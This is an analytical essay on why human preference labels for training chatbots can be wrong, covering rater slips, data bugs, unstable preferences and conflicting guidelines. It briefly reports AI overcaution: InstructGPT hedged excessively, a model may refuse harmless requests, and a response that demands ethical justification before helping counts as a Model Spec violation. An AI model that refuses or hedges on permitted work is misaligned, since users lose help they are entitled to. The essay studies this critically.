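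The employer may be partly responsible for insincere answers if it hints at what it wants. In Wang and colleagues' own data, labels from raters managed by Scale AI, who handled general, science and coding prompts, cluster around "better" in either direction. Labels from raters managed by Translated, who handled prompts in languages other than English, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. If so, a rater who slightly preferred B might have labeled it "better", which overstates the preference but gets its direction right.

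They also suggest that the responses to the multilingual prompts may really have differed less in quality, because those prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection whose prompts may be easier. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels still cluster away from zero, which is some evidence against this explanation. But coding tasks may be harder for other reasons. Distinguishing between the explanations would require both companies' raters to label the same pairs.

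Researchers can make the answer they want harder to guess. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studies how chatbots use what they remember about a user, so raters might assume the researchers favour personalised answers. It asks raters which response they prefer overall, and its instructions don't present more personalisation as desirable. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* hides from raters which model wrote each response and which response an automatic scorer ranks higher.

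### Errors after the click

A label can also go wrong after the rater has finished. A program might swap two columns or convert a low score into a high one. The people handling the data are then at fault, and the rater never sees the altered record, so can't recognise the error.

According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, meant that corrected ratings selected a different preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Wu cites no source, but the figure appears to come from Argilla, a data annotation software company, which described the problem when it released the model Notus 7B. Argilla's account doesn't attribute the changes in preferred response to the bug.

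*UltraFeedback* (2023) explains that an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, critiqued and scored the responses in the dataset. The bug therefore shows how a record can become corrupted, but it isn't evidence about human raters.

Argilla's staff found the bug by sorting the data by overall score and reading the top entries. Some responses had the highest possible score, 10, but a scathing critique. A team member posting on GitHub as dvsrepo (2023) explained in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one. Most of the responses with a 10 that dvsrepo had checked were "totally useless" according to their critiques.

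Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. That is roughly 3% of the dataset at most, since the GitHub discussion mentions a subset of 62,670 records. The count is approximate, partly because the team searched for negative critiques with a sentiment detection program that made mistakes. One critique complained that the response contained no output, and the program rated it 99% positive.

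The figure of nearly half comes from Argilla's separate decision to rank responses by the average of four other GPT-4 ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, instead of the overall scores, which the team was still repairing. This changed the preferred response in about 50% of cases. An overall score and an average of four ratings can favour different responses even when both are recorded correctly, so the bug probably didn't cause most of these changes. Argilla left open which measure would work better once the overall scores were fixed.

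## What if the rater had no settled preference?

A slip can only happen if the rater has a preference. Suppose a rater reads both answers about bread, has no view about which is better, and clicks B because the form requires an answer. The rater hasn't formed a judgment, not even that the answers are equally good. So the rater can't have misreported a judgment by clicking B, and changing the label to A wouldn't make it more accurate.

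Another rater might form a preference while labeling. They first notice that B is friendly and come to prefer it. If they had just labeled a dozen long answers, they might have first noticed that A is short and preferred A.

The first rater's answer is a non-attitude and the second's expresses a constructed preference. Both ideas are older than language models.

### Answers from people with no opinion

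The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using surveys in which the same people answered the same political questions at different times. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, people's earlier answers on several issues did not predict their later ones well. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion to report. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

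A changed answer doesn't prove that someone had no opinion, since people can change their minds in a few months. Other signs of a non-attitude are that it doesn't predict what the person does or fit with their views on related questions, and that the spread of answers shifts a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

Raters are better placed than many of Converse's respondents because they have two concrete responses in front of them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably draw on stable preferences. They worry more about judgments about values and about unfamiliar subjects.

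### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet offers a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. Its average payoff is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
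- The long shot offers a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. Its average payoff is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

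Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that sellers start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk. The safe bet's $4 needs almost no adjustment, while the long shot's $16 needs a lot, and sellers don't adjust it enough. The students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their average payoff and the long shots $3.56 above theirs. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

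Slips can't explain this, because they wouldn't favor one direction so heavily. In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite combination occurred in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each answer reflects a single true ranking with occasional random errors, and no error rates reproduced the results. Indifference doesn't explain it either, since students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them.

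The effect persisted when 14 students played for real money after long, careful instructions. Eleven of them reversed a preference at least once. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported the effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three. Each time he had also priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safe bet. Lichtenstein showed him that he could lose points this way by paying 550 for the long shot, swapping it for the safe bet he preferred, and selling that for 401. He would again own neither bet, but have 149 fewer points. The student agreed that this "ain't so good" and thought he might change something. But he also said that a price below 400 would not reflect what the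 long shot was worth to him, and that he would not be happier playing the long shot.

Choosing and pricing can draw attention to different features of the same bets, so we can't assume that his choice revealed his real preference and that pricing distorted it. In another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the amounts people could lose affected their choices but not their prices, and the amounts they could win affected their prices but not their choices. If the student had no ranking before someone asked him for one, neither answer misreported a preference.

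### Does this happen with chatbot responses?

Raters can score each response or choose between two. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 people on a computer science course to do both with the same pairs of responses. A person's scores and choice matched 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible answer. In 12% of cases, the scores favoured one response and the choice favoured the other. Two different people choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time, so a person's choice matched their own scores about as often as it matched a classmate's choice.

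Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure different things. This fits the gambling results, but no rater did either task twice, so some of the mismatch between scores and choices may be ordinary inconsistency. The instructions also didn't define "quality", so raters may have interpreted it differently when scoring than when choosing.

The way a response appears on the screen can also affect votes. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, typically over about 4 seconds, while a stored one typically appeared in full in 0.3 seconds. For 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and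 29% when it appeared at once.

Voters didn't mention speed, but the site didn't list it as a reason they could give. They were 23 percentage points less likely to call the same text complete when it appeared all at once, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Perhaps it looked like a stock answer, or perhaps they skimmed it, in which case some votes were based on a false belief about what the answer contained. Different people saw the two versions, so nobody reversed their own preference. But a preference that depends this much on how the text is delivered is hard to describe as a settled view of the text.

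### The 44 inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

Some PRISM raters had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. The researchers collected 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical but the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases as follows:

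| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

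A measurement artifact, in their terms, is a rating that results from confusion or careless reading. They had no direct evidence of what raters were thinking, so they reasoned from the content. They called a case a non-attitude if they could not imagine why anyone would prefer a higher or lower rating, as with the greeting, and a constructed preference if they could see two reasonable ways to judge the response. For example, the answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which quality a rater noticed.

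Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the four about values. They see this as support for their categories, but they had used the content of the cases to assign the categories, so a strong association between the two was likely from the start. The result also fits poorly with their concern that non-attitudes are a problem for judgments about values. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

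These are also ratings rather than comparisons, so a different score may only reflect a different use of the scale. Someone might rate a greeting 50 because it is ordinary and later rate it 100 because nothing is wrong with it, without changing their opinion of it. In a comparison, that shift would apply to both responses and might not change which one they chose. The rating of 10 is harder to explain this way.

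The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Someone who rated the same exchange 80 and then 82 would have been left out. The 25 non-attitudes are therefore 57% of these cases, not of all ratings. In a broader count, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, or 20%, had ratings at least 15 points apart. But the responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so raters may have noticed a real difference in the other 71.

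### Harm ratings that depend on wording

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at prompts that asked for much the same thing in different words. In the three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

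The researchers treat this as a constructed preference, in which the rater responded to surface wording. That is plausible, but the rater may also have misunderstood the request by taking the second prompt for a legitimate engineering question. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency as how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A person who distinguishes sharply between mild and serious invasions of privacy could therefore look inconsistent without ever contradicting themselves.

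The flips come from simulated panels of five raters, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harm. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11, so some verdicts may be close enough to the cutoff to change with the panel. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others makes the verdicts stricter, but this doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

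### Asking for the same comparison twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers more direct evidence, because its raters repeated actual comparisons. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called one "slightly better".

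Ten people are a small sample, and the other 32% may include raters who moved to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice. Others may have had a settled preference and changed their minds for good reasons. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, so one would expect them to have views. Because the figure for slight preferences was low, the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

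Hesitation may be another sign of an unsettled preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that raters who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, and it interprets the back-and-forth as indecision. But a rater can also hesitate over a hard comparison and end up with a firm view.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

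Wu tested whether raters notice when someone attributes the wrong choice to them. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. After half of the choices, they saw the response they had selected on a new page and had to explain why it was better. Four times, each person instead saw the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised that response for its "specific and accurate information".

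This doesn't make the original labels wrong. Participants made each choice with both responses in view, and the swap came afterwards. Someone can prefer A for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts was A, particularly after 20 pairs. The explanations suggest that many participants did remember something:

| What the explanation referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said this was not their choice | 18 |
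| Content of the response they had chosen | 69 |
| Content of the response they had rejected | 42 |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

So in 69 cases, people gave reasons that fit their real choice while looking at the other response. In only 42 did they clearly defend the response they had rejected. Some swaps counted as undetected may have been noticed but not reported, since nine participants never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of the sorting, although Wu reports that someone checked the initial classifications by hand.

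The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether participants had a preference when they chose, but it does give a reason to doubt one way of checking labels. Suppose a developer shows response B to a rater, says "You chose this", and asks whether they stand by it. A yes is poor evidence that the rater preferred B, because many raters would also have said yes if they had been shown A. Asking for reasons may not help, since people can find reasons for either response.

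Participants couldn't compare the responses side by side when they explained their choices, and Wu notes that professional labelling platforms often keep both responses on the screen. The result is therefore not evidence against showing a rater both responses again and asking for a fresh choice. That check is safer if it hides the earlier label, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did.

### Can a preference be a probability?

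Perhaps none of this inconsistency is a problem. On a random-utility view, how much someone likes an option varies from moment to moment, so a preference is a probability of choosing one option over another. A rater who picks A 75% of the time and B the rest weakly prefers A. Occasional labels for B are expected from such a rater, so they are neither slips nor signs that the preference is unreal.

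Variable choices can be orderly. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment that offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. One person always refused when the possible win was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, the person accepted more often as the prize grew. Someone answering at random would not produce this pattern.

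Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this view of constructed preferences is often right, and that training on such labels can be defensible. They object that this view doesn't separate constructed preferences from non-attitudes, where the variation has no preference behind it, or from variation that depends on something a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the question.

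The 68% repeat rate illustrates the first objection. If a rater picks A with probability *p* each time, independently, they give the same answer twice with probability:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If every rater picked their favoured response 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), they would repeat an answer 68% of the time, which matches the observed rate if we leave aside answers of "about the same". But we would see the same rate if raters had firm preferences about 36% of pairs and flipped a coin for the other 64%, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. To tell these apart, we would have to ask each rater about the same pair many times. Even then, we couldn't tell whether a rater who splits evenly between A and B has no view or is torn between two strong considerations.

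This objection matters less if the non-attitudes produce random labels, because these favour neither response and tend to cancel out across a large dataset. They still waste the developer's money and weaken the signal.

The second objection is stronger, because systematic influences don't cancel out. Loomes and Pogrebna found that most people's repeated choices between bets and sums of money were fairly consistent, allowing for some randomness. The classic preference reversals largely disappeared when the researchers worked out prices from those choices, but came back strongly when they asked the same people for prices directly. Each method gave regular results, but the two disagreed. The student in the interview is an extreme case, since he favoured the safe bet every time he chose and the long shot every time he set a price.

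A statement like "this rater picks A 75% of the time" is incomplete without a description of how the rater was asked. On compar:IA, the same text won about twice the share of votes when it appeared gradually as when it appeared all at once. Averaging the two figures would give a single probability, but that probability would depend on how often the site happened to reuse stored answers.

### Mistaken, uninformative or correct for the moment?

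A label that comes from a non-attitude gives no information about what the rater prefers. Taken literally as a claim that the rater prefers one answer, it is false whichever answer they picked. The only accurate label would be "no preference", which some forms don't offer. The label can also fail by other standards, as when a rater with no view about the two bread answers clicks B, the false one.

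A label that comes from a constructed preference is correct by the first standard, the rater's own preference, at the moment the rater gives it. The compar:IA visitors who voted against an answer that appeared at once did prefer the other one when they voted. The developer is mistaken to assume that they would have preferred it however the answers appeared.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. Votes on answers that appeared gradually may be what the developer needs if users will also see answers appear that way, but the delivery has distorted the result if the aim is to judge the text alone. One response is to estimate what people would prefer without such influences, which economists call preference purification, but this assumes that an underlying preference exists.

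You can't tell from a single label whether the rater's preference was settled, constructed or absent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend having raters repeat 5% to 8% of their items, with at least 20 others in between. This would expose raters who answer at random, but not one who reliably picks the longer response, because that rater would give the same answer both times.

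## When does a label break the guidelines?

Suppose a rater always picks the longer response because they like long responses, so every label matches their preference. If the guidelines require raters to pick the shorter of two equally accurate responses, this rater's labels on equally accurate pairs are still mistakes.

Under guidelines, raters judge how well the responses fit the rules instead of which one they like, so a second person can check a label without knowing the rater's taste. A baker who knowingly picks a false but friendly answer about bread reports their preference truthfully, but the label breaks the guidelines if those rank every true response above every false one.

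### Reporting your own view or applying someone else's

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation surveys raters' own views and encourages them to differ, while in prescriptive annotation raters apply one view, stated in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, but a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Moderators who think the policy is too strict still have to mark the posts it bans.

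Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference with 60 people, whom they split at random into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but the instructions differed:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
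| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high, because annotators who give most items the same label will often agree by chance.

Raters given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal opinions, and both groups tended to split over the same posts. This suggests that people fall back on their own views when a definition has little detail. A developer who asks in a sentence or two which response is "better by our standards" may therefore be collecting personal opinions without realising it.

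The high agreement under detailed guidelines doesn't prove that people applied them correctly, since 20 people can share a misreading. Labelling hate speech may also be easier to standardise than comparing two long responses, where raters have to weigh several qualities.

In a descriptive project, disagreement between raters may reflect a real difference in views or somebody's error, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. Röttger and colleagues argue that disagreement in a prescriptive project always calls for action, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. They warn that projects that never choose between the two approaches end up with labels that neither capture the range of people's views nor follow one view consistently.

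### One label under two rankings

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, from 2022, are an early example of how much a label's correctness depends on the instructions. Raters judged responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were, and these qualities can conflict. Raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because Ouyang and colleagues "really care about" those two. The researchers put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model to refuse requests raised design problems that they left for later. For example, risks differ between applications, and a model might learn to refuse harmless requests too.

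Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks for a fake text message from a bank to trick someone into revealing their PIN. One response writes a convincing message, and the other refuses. A rater who chose the message would have been right while labelling training data but wrong in the final evaluation. The responses are the same in both cases, so we can't say whether the label is correct until we know which instructions applied.

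The two rankings don't always conflict. The final instructions define a helpful response partly as one that helps users solve their task. False advice about keeping bread fresh doesn't do that, so the accurate answer is better under either ranking.

Even under the final instructions, truthfulness and harmlessness did not always come before helpfulness. Raters were to rank the more helpful response first if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to be guided by which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That depends partly on the rater's own preference, so a label can follow the guidelines because it records what the rater would like to receive.

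OpenAI also chose its raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked responses that the researchers had already judged, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

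The screened raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. An unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing people who agreed with the researchers therefore didn't produce unusually high agreement among the raters. The screening may still have worked as intended, because it also selected for sensitivity to offensive content, and people who notice more potential problems may have more to disagree about.

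Raters can find the instructions clear and still disagree, because they may interpret them differently. In a voluntary survey, all 19 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made their task clear, though the raters who didn't respond may have been less satisfied.

### What if the authors of the standard disagree?

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model whose summaries of Reddit posts were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves, and they wanted to avoid a problem in previous work, where raters had approved of summaries that researchers thought were poor.

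The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed their disagreements with a few raters and drafted instructions. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.

The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, generally in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. But they also say that there "aren't hard and fast rules" for trading these off and that raters will learn how through practice and feedback, so part of the standard was the researchers' unwritten judgment.

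On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the gap may be due to chance. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest kinds of comparison to about 80% on the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed with each other, researchers agreed about 95% of the time.

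If two researchers choose different summaries, any choice a rater makes will match one of them and contradict the other. Whether the label counts as an error then depends on which researcher checks it, so the raters were not necessarily wrong 23% of the time.

Perhaps every comparison has a right answer that researchers sometimes miss. Suppose each researcher finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

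*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.73

This gives a *q* of about 0.84. A perfect rater would match any one researcher only 84% of the time, and an auditor who used that researcher's choices as an answer key would find "errors" in 16% of the perfect rater's labels. On the same assumptions, the real raters, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, would have been right about 90% of the time. That is higher than the researchers' 84%, but the figures are too uncertain to show that the raters were better.

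The calculation assumes that a right answer exists. If one researcher cares more about coverage and another about brevity, there may be no right answer, because no rater can satisfy both standards at once.

The 95% figure doesn't establish that there was a right answer, because discussion can produce agreement in several ways. One researcher may point out that a summary mentions something that isn't in the post. If the other had overlooked this, their first choice was a mistake. Or the two may decide how much a missing detail should count. They have then added to the standard, and neither original choice violated it as it stood before. Or one of them may simply give in. To rule this out, the researchers could judge new comparisons of the same kind without talking. If they had only been deferring to each other, their agreement should fall back to its old level.

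One could define a rater's error as a label that differs from what the researchers would settle on after discussion. This is better than using one researcher's first impression, but raters would have to match a decision that nobody may have made yet. Differing from the researchers' considered judgment is also not the same as breaking the written guidelines. And it would be unfair to hold raters to a level of agreement that the researchers don't reach on the same comparisons.

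Coyne would classify this project as extension, in which raters stand in for the designers and the designers may overrule them. But the designers can overrule raters consistently only if they agree among themselves.

### Clear, vague and silent rules

Disagreements about guidelines are easier to judge if we separate labels that break a clear rule, labels that depend on one reading of a vague rule, and labels that no rule covers.

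Some rules leave little room for interpretation. In one InstructGPT evaluation, raters ranked continuations of a sentence that might be rude or offensive. If both continuations were plausible, but one was slightly more plausible and slightly more toxic, raters were supposed to rank the less toxic one higher. A rater who recognizes such a pair and still ranks the more toxic continuation first has broken the rule.

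Worked examples can also make a rule clear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public document on how its models should behave. One example in it concerns a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A response that sets out a plan complies, while one that first insists on an ethical justification is a violation. The document isn't a manual for raters, but if a project used it as one, a label favoring the second response would be wrong, even if the rater disapproved of smoking and sincerely preferred that response.

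It is harder to tell whether a label breaks a vague rule. Suppose a user wants a description of a flat for an advert. One response is lively and covers everything the user mentioned, but calls a 20-minute walk to the station "a short stroll". The other is accurate but dull, and leaves out half the details. Under InstructGPT's final instructions, raters should prefer the lively one if it is "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful". Two careful raters could both apply this rule and still disagree about whether the response meets either condition.

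*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows how much judges can differ when they apply the same guidelines. Three AI models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. One disagreement was about whether a response that deliberately gives only part of the information breaks a rule about being factual. The judges were language models, so the figures may not apply to people, and some of the disagreement may come from poor reasoning rather than vague wording in the spec.

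Rewriting an ambiguous rule can reduce disagreement about whether it was followed. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of language models judge compliance with rules in 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The judges became more consistent when the researchers revised ambiguous rules or told the judges how to interpret them. This suggests that the wording caused part of the disagreement. For example, a judge could read "minimize harm" as covering only physical harm or as including emotional harm and reputational damage.

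If two raters read a vague rule differently, it seems fair to call one of them mistaken only if something else in the guidelines, such as a definition or an example, shows which reading is correct. Otherwise, both have followed the rule as well as anyone could. Raters should follow a later clarification from then on, but it doesn't show that the earlier reading was careless.

Guidelines can also fail to cover a case. In the earlier example, a long and a short response both address whether to give a gold or a silver necklace. If both are accurate and harmless, and the guidelines don't mention length, a rater can prefer either without breaking them, though the label might still be wrong by another standard. Röttger and colleagues note that such gaps are inevitable and force raters to use their own judgment. Two clear rules can leave a similar gap if they favour different responses and nobody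 has said which takes priority.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how often principles leave the choice open. They took the 21 seed principles of Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which members of the public voted on rules for a chatbot. These include being helpful and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o then judged which of two responses each principle favoured. They distinguish three outcomes:

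- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** the principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

They applied this to two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus, the human label went against it 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF's general preference labels.

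Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that applying any general principle to a case takes interpretation, and would say the raters had misread or ignored the text. But the raters couldn't have misread the principles, because they were never given them. The researchers chose the principles afterwards, and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

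There are other reasons not to treat 28.9% as a rate of rule-breaking. A single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, so a rater who went against the consensus may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle required. When other models chose between the HH-RLHF responses, they too went against GPT-4o's consensus, in 9.3% of cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o did so in under 1%, as expected, because the consensus was based on its own reading of the principles.

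The three outcomes are still useful for anyone writing guidelines. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but is likely to create more conflicts. Making principles more specific reduces conflicts but can leave more cases uncovered. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case, and revises the document when reasonable interpretations of it lead to different behaviour.

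### The right label for the wrong reason

A label can match the guidelines even if the rater didn't apply them properly. Suppose the guidelines put truth first, and a rater picks the accurate answer only because it is shorter. The label is correct, but the rater will choose the wrong answer whenever the false one is shorter.

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) looked for cases like this in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. Their raters used 12 guidelines to decide whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Two people labelled 200 sentences directly. Another two, who never saw the labels "subjective" and "objective", recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted their answers into labels.

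The raters who recorded guidelines disagreed about them in 115 cases. In 66 of these, their choices still led to the same label, and in 58 of the 66 they had selected no guidelines in common. An ordinary dataset would have recorded these cases as agreement. The raters who labelled directly said they came to rely more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have absorbed the guidelines by then, but their labels can't show whether they had.

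Ruggeri and colleagues argue that a correct label reached through the wrong guideline violates prescriptive annotation. That is a fair criticism of how the rater worked, but the label is what the guidelines require, and changing it would make the dataset worse. Recording which guidelines raters apply is useful mainly for finding raters whose method will fail on other items. It takes about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for direct labelling.

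### Is a label mistaken if it follows a bad rule?

Ouyang and colleagues instructed raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). They suspect that raters therefore tended to reward hedging, and that the model learned to hedge too much. A pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed would probably explode, but when someone asked what would happen, InstructGPT replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved and listed several possible outcomes.

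If the rule required raters to prefer hedging, their labels were correct by the guidelines, and the mistake was the researchers'. But humility doesn't require doubting the obvious, so some raters may have stretched a reasonable rule too far. Retraining the raters would help if they misapplied the rule. If the rule itself was bad, the developer has to rewrite it and relabel the pairs it affected, since raters who followed it more closely would make the problem worse.

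Someone might object that a rule includes its purpose, so following its wording to an absurd result can also break it. American courts have a version of this idea called the absurdity doctrine. As He and colleagues describe it, a court may disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. Suppose the guidelines say to prefer the shorter response, and a user asks for a 2,000-word story. A rater who picks a one-sentence story over a complete one has followed the wording, but has surely misunderstood what the people who wrote the guidelines wanted.

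The objection works for cases like this, where any sensible reader can see the rule's purpose. Extending it further is risky, because raters who may set aside absurd rules can also set aside rules they merely dislike, and the guidelines would then do much less to keep labels consistent. Judges have to give reasons, and higher courts can review them, but raters usually don't explain their labels. It seems safer to let raters flag a pair when a rule gives a strange result, so that the people who wrote the rule can decide.

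A rule can also be bad because it contains a factual error that raters have no reason to suspect. Suppose the guidelines include a reference answer that wrongly says bread stays fresh longer in the fridge, and require raters to prefer the response that matches it. A rater who picks the false response has followed the guidelines exactly.

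## Can a sincere preference rest on a factual mistake?

A rater can make no slips, follow the guidelines, and still choose a response because of a factual mistake. The rater who picked B because they believed its claim about the fridge wanted an accurate answer but chose the false one.

A misinformed preference is a sincere preference that depends on a false belief about the responses. The counterfactual test for one is whether a rater who prefers B to A, and believes something false about either response, would prefer A if that belief alone were corrected. This builds on Hume's remark that a desire resting on a false supposition tends to disappear when the supposition does.

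### Applying the test to the bread example

With the invented values used earlier, the rater who believed B switches to A after learning that bread goes stale faster in the fridge, so the original preference for B was misinformed.

A second rater also believes B but cares more about warmth. This rater values a warm, true answer at 10, a warm, false one at 6, a curt, true one at 5 and a curt, false one at 0. They are 80% sure that B is right, so B's utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 and A's is 0.2 × 5 = 1. After the correction, B's utility is 6 and A's is 5, so the rater still prefers B. They were as wrong about bread as the first rater, but the false belief didn't change their choice.

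The baker who sees B's error and likes it anyway has no false belief to correct.

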